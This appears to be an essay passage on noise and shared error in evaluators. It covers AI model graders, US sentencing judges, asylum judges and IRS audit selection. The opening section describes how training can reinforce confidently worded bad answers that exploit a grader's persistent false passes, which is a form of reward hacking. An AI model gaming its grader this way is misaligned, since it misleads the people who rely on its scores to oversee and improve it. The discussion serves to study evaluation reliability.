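A shared error can grow during AI training because the model adapts to its grader. The grader described earlier passes 90 percent of good answers and 30 percent of bad ones. If its errors are resampled, every good answer receives an average reward of 0.9 and every bad one 0.3, so training does not favor one kind of bad answer over another. Rad and colleagues conclude that such noise changes the speed of learning but not its direction, as long as *J* is above zero.

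Suppose the errors on bad answers are persistent, and the 30 percent that pass are the ones written in a confident tone. Good answers still pass 90 percent of the time, whatever their tone. A confident bad answer always earns 1, slightly more than a good answer earns on average, so training makes confident bad answers more common. As they replace the other bad answers, the share of bad answers that pass rises from 30 percent towards 100 percent, and *J* falls from 0.6 towards −0.1, even though the grader has not changed.

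*Checking the Checkers* (2026) states that a model can learn to trigger or avoid a systematic error, but not a random one. It calls a systematic false pass "exploitable" if the model can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. A persistent error is therefore not always harmful. If a grader passes confident bad answers but the model never writes one, training cannot reinforce them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) likewise finds that a grader's initial error rate does not fully explain the outcome of training.

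Checking whether a grader agrees with itself won't reveal an error that graders share. Norman and colleagues found two graders that had test-retest reliability above 0.95 but also substantial position bias. The same kind of adaptation occurred in sentencing, where lawyers learned which facts changed the guideline range and bargained over them.

### One model deciding everywhere

Adding graders from other companies reduces the effect of one grader's persistent errors only if the graders make different errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time,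 compared with the 99.99 percent expected from independent errors. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, who were often divided, so some of these errors may be defensible readings.

A standard formula converts the correlation between graders' errors into an effective number of independent graders:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of graders and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two graders. The graders count as *n* independent graders if ρ is 0 and as one if ρ is 1. In Kohli's test ρ was 0.39, so the nine models counted as about 2.2 independent graders, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. Copies of one model are even less independent. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies forecasting together counted as about 1.4 independent forecasters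 and did no better than one copy.

More accurate graders don't necessarily make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on comparisons with known answers. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.4 independent graders. Their majority vote was right 93.3 percent of the time, little better than a single grader. Ten graders built from weaker models counted as 3.75 independent graders on the same comparisons, but they were less accurate, and their majority vote was right only 60 percent of the time, with ties counted as wrong.

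Graders can also share errors with the models they grade. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of four-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. A grader that makes the same error as the model it grades will mark the wrong answer as right. In the study's tests, graders overrated models less accurate than themselves.

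Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for the wider concern that many institutions rely on one model, or on models that make similar errors. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10 percent of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, 1 in 1,000 qualified applicants is rejected by all three. If they use the same model, 100 in 1,000 are rejected by all three, although each employer's error rate is still 10 percent. Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the problem in 2021. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisy, independent evaluators would.

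Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer ranked real résumés with a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter. Even with 20 employers, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been about 0.3 percent. The comparison overstates the harm, since every employer should reject an unsuitable applicant. Independent errors also protect applicants only because they can try elsewhere, which a defendant sentenced once by one judge cannot do.

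Models may also fail together because a question is hard, so it is unclear how much of the correlation comes from the models themselves. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) adjusted for difficulty, and the excess correlation shrank sharply and in some cases became slightly negative. But they estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, so a mistake that all the models shared would make a question look hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation seemed to disappear, and it returned as they added other companies' models.

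Kohli avoided this problem by estimating difficulty from human disagreement, and Hossain and colleagues did so by using weaker models' errors. In both cases, most of the shared error remained after they accounted for difficulty. The cause of shared error doesn't affect the result of a majority vote, because graders that are wrong together outvote the others either way. It does affect the remedy, because a different kind of grader may correct a shared misconception but may do no better on a question that is hard for everyone.

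### The case for reducing noise anyway

Someone assigned a harsh judge gains nothing from the court being right on average. Fischman also points out that consistency has value even when decisions are wrong, because people can plan around a rule that courts apply predictably. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that it may matter more for a rule to be settled than for it to be "settled right".

Scholars disagree more about whether unequal treatment is a separate wrong. Fischman notes that some regard it only as evidence that at least one of the sentences was mistaken. Suppose two equally guilty offenders each deserve five years, but one gets five and the other ten. On that view, giving both ten years would make matters worse, because a second person would serve five years too many. Frankel would have accepted harsher sentences in return for less disparity, so he seems committed to saying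 that the change could be an improvement.

Noise can also make shared error harder to detect. Suppose a court gives one group of offenders three months more than another for the same crimes, and an auditor compares 100 sentences from each group. If sentences for similar cases have a standard deviation of 20 months, the standard error of the difference between the groups is about 2.8 months, so the auditor could easily put the three-month gap down to chance. If the standard deviation is 5 months, the standard error is 0.7 months and the bias is obvious. Reducing noise can therefore help correct bias. Noise is less of an obstacle with AI graders, since researchers can repeat each grading and average the results. If nearly everyone shares a mistake, as in Fischman's court, the dissenter's decisions may be the only sign of it.

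The right view for a given system depends partly on how large its noise is, since a difference of a few weeks between judges' sentences matters less than one of several years. It also depends on whether the noise averages out, as it can over the thousands of grades in a training run but not for an offender who receives a single sentence. Finally, it depends on whether the methods that reduce noise also preserve errors. Guidelines, precedents and worked examples make new decisions resemble earlier ones, including wrong ones.

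## How far a court outcome depends on the judge

One of the files in the 1974 Second Circuit study described a man in his early twenties who had pleaded guilty to robbing a bank. He had three earlier convictions and faced charges for other bank robberies. Partridge and Eldridge could rank the sentences of 48 federal judges. Sixteen gave him ten years, twelve gave him fifteen years or more, and seven gave him five.

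The table shows the prison terms in this case and three others, leaving out fines and any probation after prison. Between 39 and 48 judges sentenced each offender, so the twelve longest and twelve shortest sentences each make up roughly a quarter of the total, and the twelfth from either end is the cutoff.

| Offence | Most severe | 12th most severe | Median | 12th least severe | Least severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
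| Extortionate lending and tax offences | 20 years | 15 years | 10 years | 8 years | 3 years |
| Bank robbery | 18 years | 15 years | 10 years | 7½ years | 5 years |
| Possession of heroin | 2 years | 18 months | 1 year | 6 months | probation |
| Transporting stolen securities | 3 years | 6 months | probation | probation | probation |

In sixteen of the twenty representative cases, the judges disagreed on whether the offender should go to prison. In the other four, they all chose prison. Parole reduced some of the differences in the length of prison terms, but not the difference between a judge who chose prison and one who chose probation. In the lending case, the stated terms ran from three to twenty years, but the time before the offender could first get parole ran from one year to six years and eight months.

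Few of the judges were consistently harsh or lenient. Partridge and Eldridge ranked the 50 judges from most to least severe in each of thirteen cases. The average rank of 29 judges was within three places of the middle, yet 26 of those 29 gave one of the ten most severe sentences in at least one case and one of the ten least severe in another. Only three judges stayed near one end of the list throughout. Most of the disagreement was therefore pattern noise, perhaps with some occasion noise, and removing the few consistently harsh or lenient judges would hardly have reduced it.

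Partridge and Eldridge could not find groups of judges whose rankings rose and fell together. But in a later summary of the study, the U.S. Sentencing Commission wrote that some judges were relatively lenient with drug traffickers and harsh with white-collar offenders, while others were the reverse.

The study also tested whether particular facts caused the disagreement. The last ten files came in two versions, and each version went to half of the judges. In the first version of one file, the offender's four arrests had led to a fine, probation and a month in jail. In the second, they had led only to a small fine. Judges who read the first version gave markedly heavier sentences, but neither group agreed more closely than the other. In another case, 19 of 47 judges said they would have reduced the sentence if the defendant had pleaded guilty, while 24 said they would not have changed it.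 Partridge and Eldridge concluded that settling such questions would do little to narrow the overall spread of sentences.

The 1981 survey by Clancy and colleagues looked further into the causes. Each of its sixteen invented cases consisted of seven facts about a bank robbery or a fraud, such as the offender's age and record. The survey did not publish the range of sentences for each case, but its sums of squares imply a typical spread. Dividing them by the 3,328 sentences (208 judges times 16 cases) gives a standard deviation within a case of about 4.3 years, when the average term was seven years. The judges' overall severity contributed about 2.7 years to this and everything else about 3.4 years. (The squares of the two parts add up, not the parts themselves.)

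The judge mattered even more for other parts of the sentence, such as supervised time after release. The facts of the case accounted for 45 percent of the variance in prison terms. For supervised time, they accounted for only 1 percent, while differences in how long judges generally required supervision accounted for 55 percent.

Judges also disagreed about what a sentence was for. A majority agreed on its main purpose in only three of the sixteen cases. Where the choice of purpose made a clear difference, judges who wanted to keep the offender from committing more crimes usually gave the longest terms, and those who wanted to rehabilitate the offender usually gave the shortest. Among 116 judges who answered further questions, region and general attitudes explained about 40 percent of the variance in their average prison terms. Self-described liberals gave shorter terms than conservatives,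 and southern judges gave longer terms than others.

These percentages depend on how Clancy and colleagues designed the cases. Each case gave seven facts, far fewer than a judge normally has, and more information might have removed some of the disagreement. But the cases also used extremes, such as no arrests or twelve, which made them easier to tell apart than ordinary cases. With more ordinary cases, the facts would probably have explained less of the variance and the judge more.

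### Real sentences

Judges in real courts don't decide identical cases, so studies of their records rely on cases being assigned at random. For each of 159 federal courthouses, TRAC compared the judge with the highest median sentence to the judge with the lowest, using sentences from 2016 to 2020, when the federal sentencing guidelines were only advisory. Half of the courthouses had a gap of 16 months or more. Five had gaps of more than 60 months: Tampa and Orlando in Florida, Philadelphia, Greenbelt in Maryland and Benton in Illinois. Seven courthouses had no gap.

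Among Philadelphia's 23 judges, the median prison sentence ranged from 0 to 64 months. A median of 0 means that the judge gave no prison time to at least half of the people they sentenced. The other judges' medians were spread across the whole range, so the gap did not come from one unusual judge.

TRAC cautions that a difference between judges is not necessarily an unwarranted disparity, because judges need discretion to consider all the circumstances of a case. But when cases are assigned at random, discretion can explain a large gap between judges only if they respond differently to similar circumstances. Whether that difference is unwarranted depends on whether the law allows both responses.

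The gap between the highest and lowest judge is also larger than the typical difference between judges, and luck widens it. Suppose all the judges in a courthouse sentence identically, and individual sentences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40 months. If each judge sentences 225 people, the average for the twelve big-city courthouses that TRAC examined more closely, luck will typically shift a judge's median by about 3 months. With 23 judges, the highest and lowest medians will be about 13 months apart on average. If each judge sentences only 50 people, the minimum for inclusion in the study, the expected gap is about 27 months. Luck is not a plausible explanation for Philadelphia's gap of 64 months. Miami's 12 judges had a gap of 16 months, not far above the 11 months that luck would produce under these assumptions.

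Differences in case mix can widen the gap further. Senior judges, who have officially retired but still hear cases, may have some control over which cases they take. Courts also assign whole cases, so a single drug conspiracy can bring one judge a dozen defendants who all face long sentences. TRAC's *Examining Current Federal Sentencing Practices*, which covers 2007 to 2011, found larger differences between judges in the same courthouse than chance would explain in 62 percent of 154 courthouses. When TRAC left out senior judges and those who had not served for the whole period, the figure was 56 percent of 93 courthouses. Some of this drop may have come from comparing fewer judges, which makes real differences harder to detect.

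The measured gap between judges also depends on whether medians or averages are compared. In TRAC's *Seeing Justice Done*, which used cases from 2014 to 2018, the median sentences of Brooklyn's 18 judges differed by at most 18 months, but their average sentences differed by as much as 59 months. A few very long sentences can raise a judge's average without changing the median.

The same study gives an example of pattern noise in real sentences. In 2018, Judge T. S. Ellis of Alexandria, Virginia, who sentenced Donald Trump's former campaign chairman Paul Manafort the following year, gave much longer sentences on average than his colleagues. But his average for white-collar offenders was the lowest in the courthouse. That average covers only 11 of the 73 people he sentenced in 2018, so the example would be weak on its own, but TRAC found a similar pattern over five years.

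A sentence can depend on the prosecutor as well as the judge. Cassia Spohn and her co-authors analysed 2,686 cases from Minnesota, Nebraska and southern Iowa. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, they found that sentences could differ by up to six and a half months depending on the judge and by a year depending on the prosecutor. In TRAC's comparisons, random assignment should also even out the effect of prosecutors, unless prosecutors can steer cases to particular judges or the choice of judge affects which prosecutor gets the case.

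### Asylum decisions

The largest differences between judges are in asylum cases. US immigration judges, who work for the Justice Department, decide whether people who fear persecution at home can stay. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag found that a Colombian applicant in Miami had a 5 percent chance of winning asylum from one judge and 88 percent from another in the same building. Both figures are for Colombians, so the gap can't be due to nationality, one of the main ways the judges' caseloads could differ.

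The gaps have remained very wide. In TRAC's *Court-by-Court Disparity in Asylum Decisions*, from the same period, New York judges' denial rates range from 9.5 to 91.6 percent. Over the six years to August 2025, according to TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), one San Francisco judge granted 4.8 percent of asylum claims and another granted 97.1 percent. New York judges' grant rates ranged from 2.6 to 92.4 percent.

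Luck alone cannot explain gaps of that size. TRAC includes only judges who have decided at least 100 asylum claims. The previous year's report included 79 judges in New York. If each of them had decided 100 claims, and every claim had an even chance of success, the gap between the highest and lowest grant rates would typically be about 24 percentage points.

Differences in caseloads are a more serious concern. TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) notes that results depend strongly on the applicant's nationality and on whether the applicant has a lawyer. Some judges also have specialised caseloads, so their denial rates can differ from their colleagues' for good reason. Larger courts tend to have wider gaps between judges, since they are more likely to include a judge with unusual views, but size is only part of the explanation. Miami's 34 judges had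 denial rates within 29 percentage points of one another. The courts in El Paso and Tucson each had five judges, but the gap was 66 points in El Paso and 16 in Tucson.

Judges' backgrounds also seem to matter. Documented's *Trump Admin Fired NYC Immigration Judges With the Highest Asylum Grant Rates* reports that 22 New York judges who had worked as prosecutors for the immigration enforcement agency ICE granted asylum in 60.6 percent of cases on average between 2019 and 2024. Judges who had represented immigrants averaged 77.8 percent. This does not show that the earlier jobs caused the difference, because people with different views may choose different jobs.

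According to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), judges granted asylum in only 5.5 percent of the cases they decided in June 2026. Many of the judges were new. Since late 2024, 279 immigration judges had resigned or been fired, equivalent to 38 percent of the original bench. But judges who stayed also became stricter. Of the 130 who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026, three-quarters denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, and the median increase was 28 percentage points. A judge's grant rate is evidently not fixed, though policies and the mix of cases also changed.

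This shift makes it harder to compare judges over several years. According to TRAC, one San Francisco judge denied 48.8 percent of 1,166 claims from October 2020 to June 2026, and another denied 77.9 percent of 136. If the second judge heard most of those claims in the stricter years, part of the gap is due to timing rather than to differences between the judges. Even so, judges on one court can differ widely. Over the same period, a Houston judge denied 98.7 percent of claims, compared with 86.1 percent for the court as a whole.

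A low grant rate also limits how much judges can disagree. If two judges deciding the same claims each grant 5.5 percent, they can disagree on at most 11 percent. The court has become more consistent in this sense, though not necessarily more accurate.

### Meal breaks and previous cases

All of these studies compare one judge with another. The best-known evidence that a single judge's decisions vary with the occasion is *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which examined 1,112 rulings by eight judges on Israeli parole boards. Two meal breaks divided each day into three sessions. At the start of a session, the judges ruled in the prisoner's favor about 65 percent of the time. The rate fell to nearly zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65 percent after the break.

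Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) found that parole boards did not hear cases in random order. The boards tried to finish the cases from one prison before taking a break, and they usually heard prisoners without lawyers last. Those prisoners won only 15 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for prisoners with lawyers. The order of cases could therefore explain why approvals declined during a session, which many writers have attributed to judges being tired or hungry. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they adjusted for legal representation.

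Scheduling could produce a decline in favourable rulings even if breaks had no effect on the judges. Glöckner (2016) pointed out that favourable rulings took longer than refusals, so a judge who expected a long case might postpone it until after the break. The last cases in a session would then be mostly quick refusals. Glöckner's simulations suggest that such planning could explain at least part of the decline. The parole study therefore does not reliably estimate how much hunger or fatigue affects judges' decisions.

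In US asylum courts, a judge's previous decision appears to have a much smaller effect. In *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy* (2016), Chen, Moskowitz and Shue found that judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject a claim if they had granted the one before it. The courts usually hear cases in the order in which they were filed, so the order should be unrelated to the merits. The researchers estimated that about 2 percent of decisions would have gone the other way if the previous case had been different.

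"Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy" reports that US asylum judges were less likely to grant a claim if they had granted the previous one. It attributes this to the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a run of similar results makes the opposite result more likely. A judge who has just granted a claim may expect the next one to be weak. As this explanation predicts, the effect was stronger after longer runs of similar decisions. Another possible explanation is that a claim looks weaker to a judge who has just heard a strong one. AI graders can also be sensitive to order, although usually to the order of answers within a single comparison.

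The sequence effect of 3.3 points is an average, so it isn't directly comparable to the much larger gap of more than 90 points between San Francisco's most and least generous judges. It is also only one kind of occasion noise.

### How much of the gap is error

The evidence that judges affect outcomes is strong. Judges disagree when they read identical files, and in many courts that assign cases at random, decisions differ between judges by more than chance can explain. It is much less clear how many of these decisions are wrong.

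The two San Francisco judges who granted 4.8 and 97.1 percent of claims would disagree in at least 92.3 percent of cases if they heard the same ones. If every claim had one right answer, their average error rate would be at least 46 percent. But these judges had the lowest and highest grant rates in a large court, so the error rate for the whole court could be much lower. Fischman, using the same assumption, calculated a minimum error rate of 20 percent for Chinese applicants in New York.

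Even a minimum is hard to calculate for sentences, because the law often allowed a wide range. The bank robber in the 1974 study could have received up to twenty years, so the shortest sentence, five years, and the longest, eighteen, were both legal.

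## Tax audits and unequal treatment by a uniform rule

Large differences in treatment can arise without any disagreement between officials. The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), audits Black taxpayers at roughly three to five times the rate of other taxpayers. The agency doesn't record anyone's race, and it largely automates the selections that account for most of the gap. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and about 780,000 audits.

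Because the returns do not include race, the researchers used each filer's first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that the filer was Black. They combined these with Bayes' rule, assuming that the three are independent among people of the same race. That assumption is probably false, but using neighbourhood alone gave similar results.

The researchers then used these probabilities to estimate audit rates in two ways. The first method split each return between the groups, so that a filer with a 70 percent chance of being Black counted as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. This tends to understate the gap because it mixes the groups together. If every filer had a probability of 50 percent, the groups would appear to have equal audit rates even if their true rates differed. The second method fitted a straight line relating audits to the probability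 and used its values at 0 and 1 as the rates for non-Black and Black taxpayers. This tends to overstate the gap, because filers with the highest probabilities may also have lower incomes, which can lead to audits regardless of race.

Splitting the returns gives audit rates of 1.24 percent for Black taxpayers and 0.43 percent for others, a ratio of 2.9. Fitting the line gives about 1.7 and 0.36 percent, a ratio of 4.7. The true ratio lies between the two only if the methods err in opposite directions. The researchers checked this by matching about 2.5 million returns to North Carolina voter records, in which people report their own race. In the matched returns, the methods erred in opposite directions, as expected. The range of 2.9 to 4.7 comes from the study's July 2024 manuscript. The Quarterly Journal of Economics published the study that September.

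### The earned income tax credit

Most of the gap involves people who claim the earned income tax credit (EITC), a benefit for low- and middle-income workers. The credit is refundable, so the government pays out any part of it that exceeds the tax a person owes. In 2014 it was worth up to $6,143 for a family with three or more children. The IRS audited 1.45 percent of claimants that year, compared with 0.31 percent of other taxpayers.

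Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the earned income tax credit, but Elzayn and colleagues attribute only about a fifth of the racial gap in audit rates to this. They attribute 70 to 73 percent of the gap to the IRS auditing Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants. Other ways of dividing up the gap put that share between 32 and 83 percent.

Black claimants might have faced more audits because they underreported more tax. Testing this is difficult, because the IRS learns how much someone underreported only by auditing them. But it also audits a small random sample of taxpayers almost line by line, and the researchers used 71,878 of these audits from 2010 to 2014. For each race and each band of underreporting, they calculated:

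P(audit | race, amount) = P(amount | audit, race) × P(audit | race) / P(amount | race)

Suppose the IRS audits 1 percent of a group, and 20 percent of those audited underreported by about $5,000. If the random audits show that only 10 percent of the whole group underreported by that much, the audit rate for such people is 0.20 × 1 percent / 0.10, or 2 percent. In the real data, Black claimants tended to underreport more, but the IRS also audited them at a higher rate than other claimants who underreported by similar amounts.

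### What the selection program was built to find

An automated program called the Dependent Database selected, without human review, about three-quarters of the EITC returns that the IRS audited. Its details are confidential, but government documents describe its purpose as finding people who don't qualify for refundable credits, which is a narrower target than finding unpaid tax.

Suppose one taxpayer wrongly claims a nephew who lived elsewhere for most of the year, and receives $3,000 too much in tax credits. Another hides business income, which also brings in $3,000 too much in credits and avoids $12,000 in tax. A program that ranks returns by wrongly claimed credits ranks the two equally, but one that uses total unpaid tax ranks the second higher, with $15,000 compared to $3,000.

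Elzayn and colleagues tested how much the target matters by simulating different selection rules on the randomly audited EITC returns, for which the true amounts were known. Each rule chose the top 1.45 percent of returns. Some rules ranked the returns by the true amounts, which no tax agency could know in advance. Others ranked them by the predictions of a statistical model that had largely the same information as the IRS. The table shows the resulting audit rates, calculated with the method that tends to understate the racial gap.

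| Selection rule | Black claimants | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits for 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted wrongly claimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Known wrongly claimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Known total unpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the target to total unpaid tax reverses the gap, because the two targets select returns with different mistakes, and those mistakes aren't equally common in the two groups. Among returns with the largest amounts of wrongly claimed credits, 80 percent listed a child or other dependent whom the taxpayer wasn't entitled to claim. The random audits found this error on about 27 percent of Black claimants' returns and 16 percent of other claimants'. One likely reason is that unmarried people can't claim a partner's child, even if they help support the child, and Black Americans are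 less likely to be married.

Of the returns with the most unpaid tax, 86 percent underreported business income. Credits have a maximum value, but there is no limit on the income a person can hide, so the largest sums of unpaid tax come from people who earn a lot but report so little that they seem to qualify for the credit. These people are disproportionately non-Black.

Nobody outside the government can check this explanation against the program itself. The best evidence for it is that the simulated rule for predicting wrongly claimed credits produced a gap of 1.75 percentage points, close to the actual gap of 1.96.

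The IRS also had a practical reason to prefer credit audits. It conducts most of them by mail, at an average cost of about $23, but auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs about $370. Choosing audits by total unpaid tax would raise the share of such returns among EITC audits from 3 to 93 percent and make the audits nearly ten times as expensive overall. The researchers calculate that the extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost, but the IRS would need more skilled examiners, whose numbers had been falling, or would have to do fewer audits. According to *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), the number of examiners who audit in person fell by 25 to 40 percent from 2010 to 2019, while the number who audit by mail fell by 15 percent.

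### How much of the gap is bias

Whether the audit gap is bias, meaning error in a constant direction, depends on what audits should aim for. If they should find as much unpaid tax as possible, the gap runs in the wrong direction, because Black claimants should be audited less often than others. But wrongly paid credits account for about a quarter of EITC spending, and an agency could reasonably choose to focus on them. Some of the gap would then be justified. Even a program that perfectly identified wrongly claimed credits would audit Black claimants more often, by 1.08 percentage points, though the actual gap was almost twice as large.

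Prediction errors may explain some of the excess. The IRS uses birth records to check whether a child is related to the person claiming the credit. Elzayn and colleagues found that these records lacked the father's identity substantially more often for children claimed by Black taxpayers, while information about mothers was missing about equally often. The missing information about fathers is a persistent error because it would still be missing if the program scored the return again.

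The IRS's measure of success may also have favoured the wrong audits. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, examined the "no-change rate", the share of audits that yield no additional revenue. The IRS tries to keep this rate low, but it counts an audit as successful when the taxpayer simply doesn't reply. IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply to its letters. Because the IRS plans new audits partly from past results, it could select people who don't answer letters instead of people who broke the rules.

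IRS officials have said that taxpayers with similar levels of noncompliance should face a similar risk of audit. The program didn't meet that standard even for the noncompliance it targeted, wrongly claimed credits, because Black claimants were audited at higher rates than others who had wrongly claimed similar amounts. Sending the program the same return twice, as Partridge and Eldridge sent the same files to many judges, would not have revealed this disparity. Changing only the taxpayer's race would not have revealed it either, because the program doesn't use race.

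### What the IRS changed

Werfel (2023), then the IRS commissioner, told members of Congress in a September letter that the agency's own work had validated the study's general findings. In a May letter, he had said only that initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers "may be audited at higher rates" than their share of the population would suggest. In September he also promised far fewer mail audits of refundable credits, and said that the IRS had changed how its risk scores used information about where children live and was testing two alternative ways of selecting returns.

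The number of Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) audits did fall. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a review by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), reports that the division handling most EITC audits started 183,607 of them in fiscal year 2023 and 86,521 in 2024, a drop of 53 percent. The division's other audits rose from 64,526 to 160,107, so its total hardly changed.

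Auditing fewer people doesn't necessarily make selection fairer. If the IRS had cut both groups' 2014 audit rates by 53 percent, the rate for Black claimants would have fallen from 3.00 to 1.41 percent, and the rate for other claimants from 1.04 to 0.49 percent. The gap would have shrunk from 1.96 to 0.92 percentage points, but Black claimants would still have been 2.9 times as likely to be audited.

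To change that ratio, the IRS would have to change how it selects returns. It introduced a new scoring model in 2024. In August of that year it began testing a model for detecting doubtful business expenses on returns claiming credits, partly to follow up the study's finding about business income. A second experimental model, intended to replace the rules for checking eligibility, was due to start in fiscal year 2025. But in May 2025 TIGTA reported that the IRS had no results yet and had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity. The IRS agreed to define measures and to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year.

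The IRS has also blamed dishonest tax preparers who put false claims on their clients' returns. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) could not verify that these preparers contributed to the gap in audit rates. The IRS estimated that Black taxpayers made up 26 percent of EITC claimants using high-risk preparers and 20 percent of all EITC claimants, a modest difference compared with the audit gap. Elzayn and colleagues also found no evidence that the use of preparers explained much of the gap.

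In fiscal year 2025, the IRS started about 264,000 audits of individuals with incomes of $400,000 or less, down from 329,000 the year before, according to TIGTA data reported by Taxgirl (2026). Audits of people above that level fell from 58,000 to 43,000, so the lower-income group's share of audits rose only slightly, from 85 to 86 percent. These figures do not include race, so they can't show whether the racial disparity has narrowed. Hood (2026), in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest*, reports that middle-income taxpayers remain the least likely to be audited.

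Pressure to audit more credit claims may return. In *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*, Cohn (2026) reports that the share of refundable tax benefits paid improperly rose from 21.9 percent in 2024 to 26.5 percent, or about $28.1 billion, in 2025. The Treasury committee believes that similar reports in the past led Congress and government watchdogs to push the IRS towards auditing EITC claimants.

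### Differences between examiners and offices

Regional differences in audit rates do not prove that local offices apply different standards. In 2021 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found that audits of earned income tax credit (EITC) returns were disproportionately common in Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee. In courts, a regional gap might mean that local judges are harsher, but the IRS selects most EITC returns for audit with a single national program. That program can produce regional gaps because the kinds of returns it flags are more common in some places.

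True inconsistency is possible wherever IRS staff use their own judgment. In some audit programs, examiners look through returns that a computer has ranked and decide which issues to pursue. They also decide whether a taxpayer's documents are good enough, and appeals officers may review the result. Data on which returns the IRS selects can't show whether two examiners would reach different conclusions about the same return. To measure that, the agency would need to give examiners identical files or assign files to them at random, as in the studies of judges.

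The quality of the IRS's help for taxpayers varies from visit to visit. Bramwell (2026), in *TIGTA Made 91 Surprise Visits to IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers*, reports that inspectors did not receive full assistance on 30 of 91 unannounced visits to 82 offices. But these visits tested help for walk-in taxpayers, so they do not show how much audit decisions vary.

Making examiners more consistent would not remove a bias they share. Suppose two examiners review valid claims for children, and both ask for a document that unmarried parents often lack. One accepts 90 percent of claims from married parents and 70 percent from unmarried parents. The other is stricter and accepts 70 and 50 percent. If both adopted the average, they would accept 80 and 60 percent. It would no longer matter which examiner a parent got, but unmarried parents would still be 20 percentage points less likely to have a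 valid claim accepted. Allowing another form of proof could close that gap, even if one examiner remained stricter.

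## How inconsistent model graders are

Testing IRS examiners by giving them identical files would take many of them off other work. The same test costs little with AI graders, and researchers have run it hundreds of thousands of times. A grader's verdict on the same answers can change when researchers run the grader again, swap the order of the answers, reword the instructions or switch to another model.

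### Repeated runs

Yagubyan had the two OpenAI models score single answers and also choose between the answers in 29 pairs, fifty times per pair. The average flip rate was 13.6 percent, so about one verdict in seven differed from the grader's most common one on that pair.

Most pairs were more stable than average. The median flip rate was 4 percent for one model and 6 percent for the other, and each model gave the same verdict all fifty times on at least eight pairs. But each model had eight pairs with flip rates above 20 percent. One pair reached 56 percent, which is possible because a tie counts as a third verdict. Most of the inconsistency came from coding, writing and reasoning tasks, while verdicts on general knowledge and role-play hardly varied.

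These figures come from hard comparisons, because Yagubyan deliberately paired answers of similar quality. A grader would be more consistent when choosing between a good answer and a bad one. The sample is also small, and the two graders, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may be more consistent.

The choice of answers matters for the single-answer scores too. About 45 percent of the variance in those scores came from rerunning the grader, and 55 percent from differences between questions. But the answers averaged more than 9 out of 10, so there were few real differences to detect. If their quality had ranged from 2 to 9, the same variation between runs would have been a much smaller share of the total variance.

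Grading each item several times and taking the majority verdict can reduce this noise. Yagubyan estimated how many votes it takes to match the majority of all fifty runs. On average, one vote matched it 86.6 percent of the time, three votes about 90 percent, and eleven votes 95 percent. The number needed depended on the flip rate. For pairs with a flip rate below 10 percent, three votes were enough to reach 95 percent. For the rest, it took fifteen votes to reach 90 percent, and fifty votes fell short of 95 percent.

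Probability theory explains the difference. Suppose there are only two possible verdicts and each run is independent. The table shows how often the majority agrees with the verdict that the grader gives more often.

| Share of single runs with the more common verdict | 3 votes | 11 votes | 51 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 80% | 90% | 99% | over 99% |
| 60% | 65% | 75% | 93% |

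Voting therefore helps least on comparisons where the grader is least certain. A developer with a fixed budget could run every comparison a few times, then use the remaining votes on those where the results are split.

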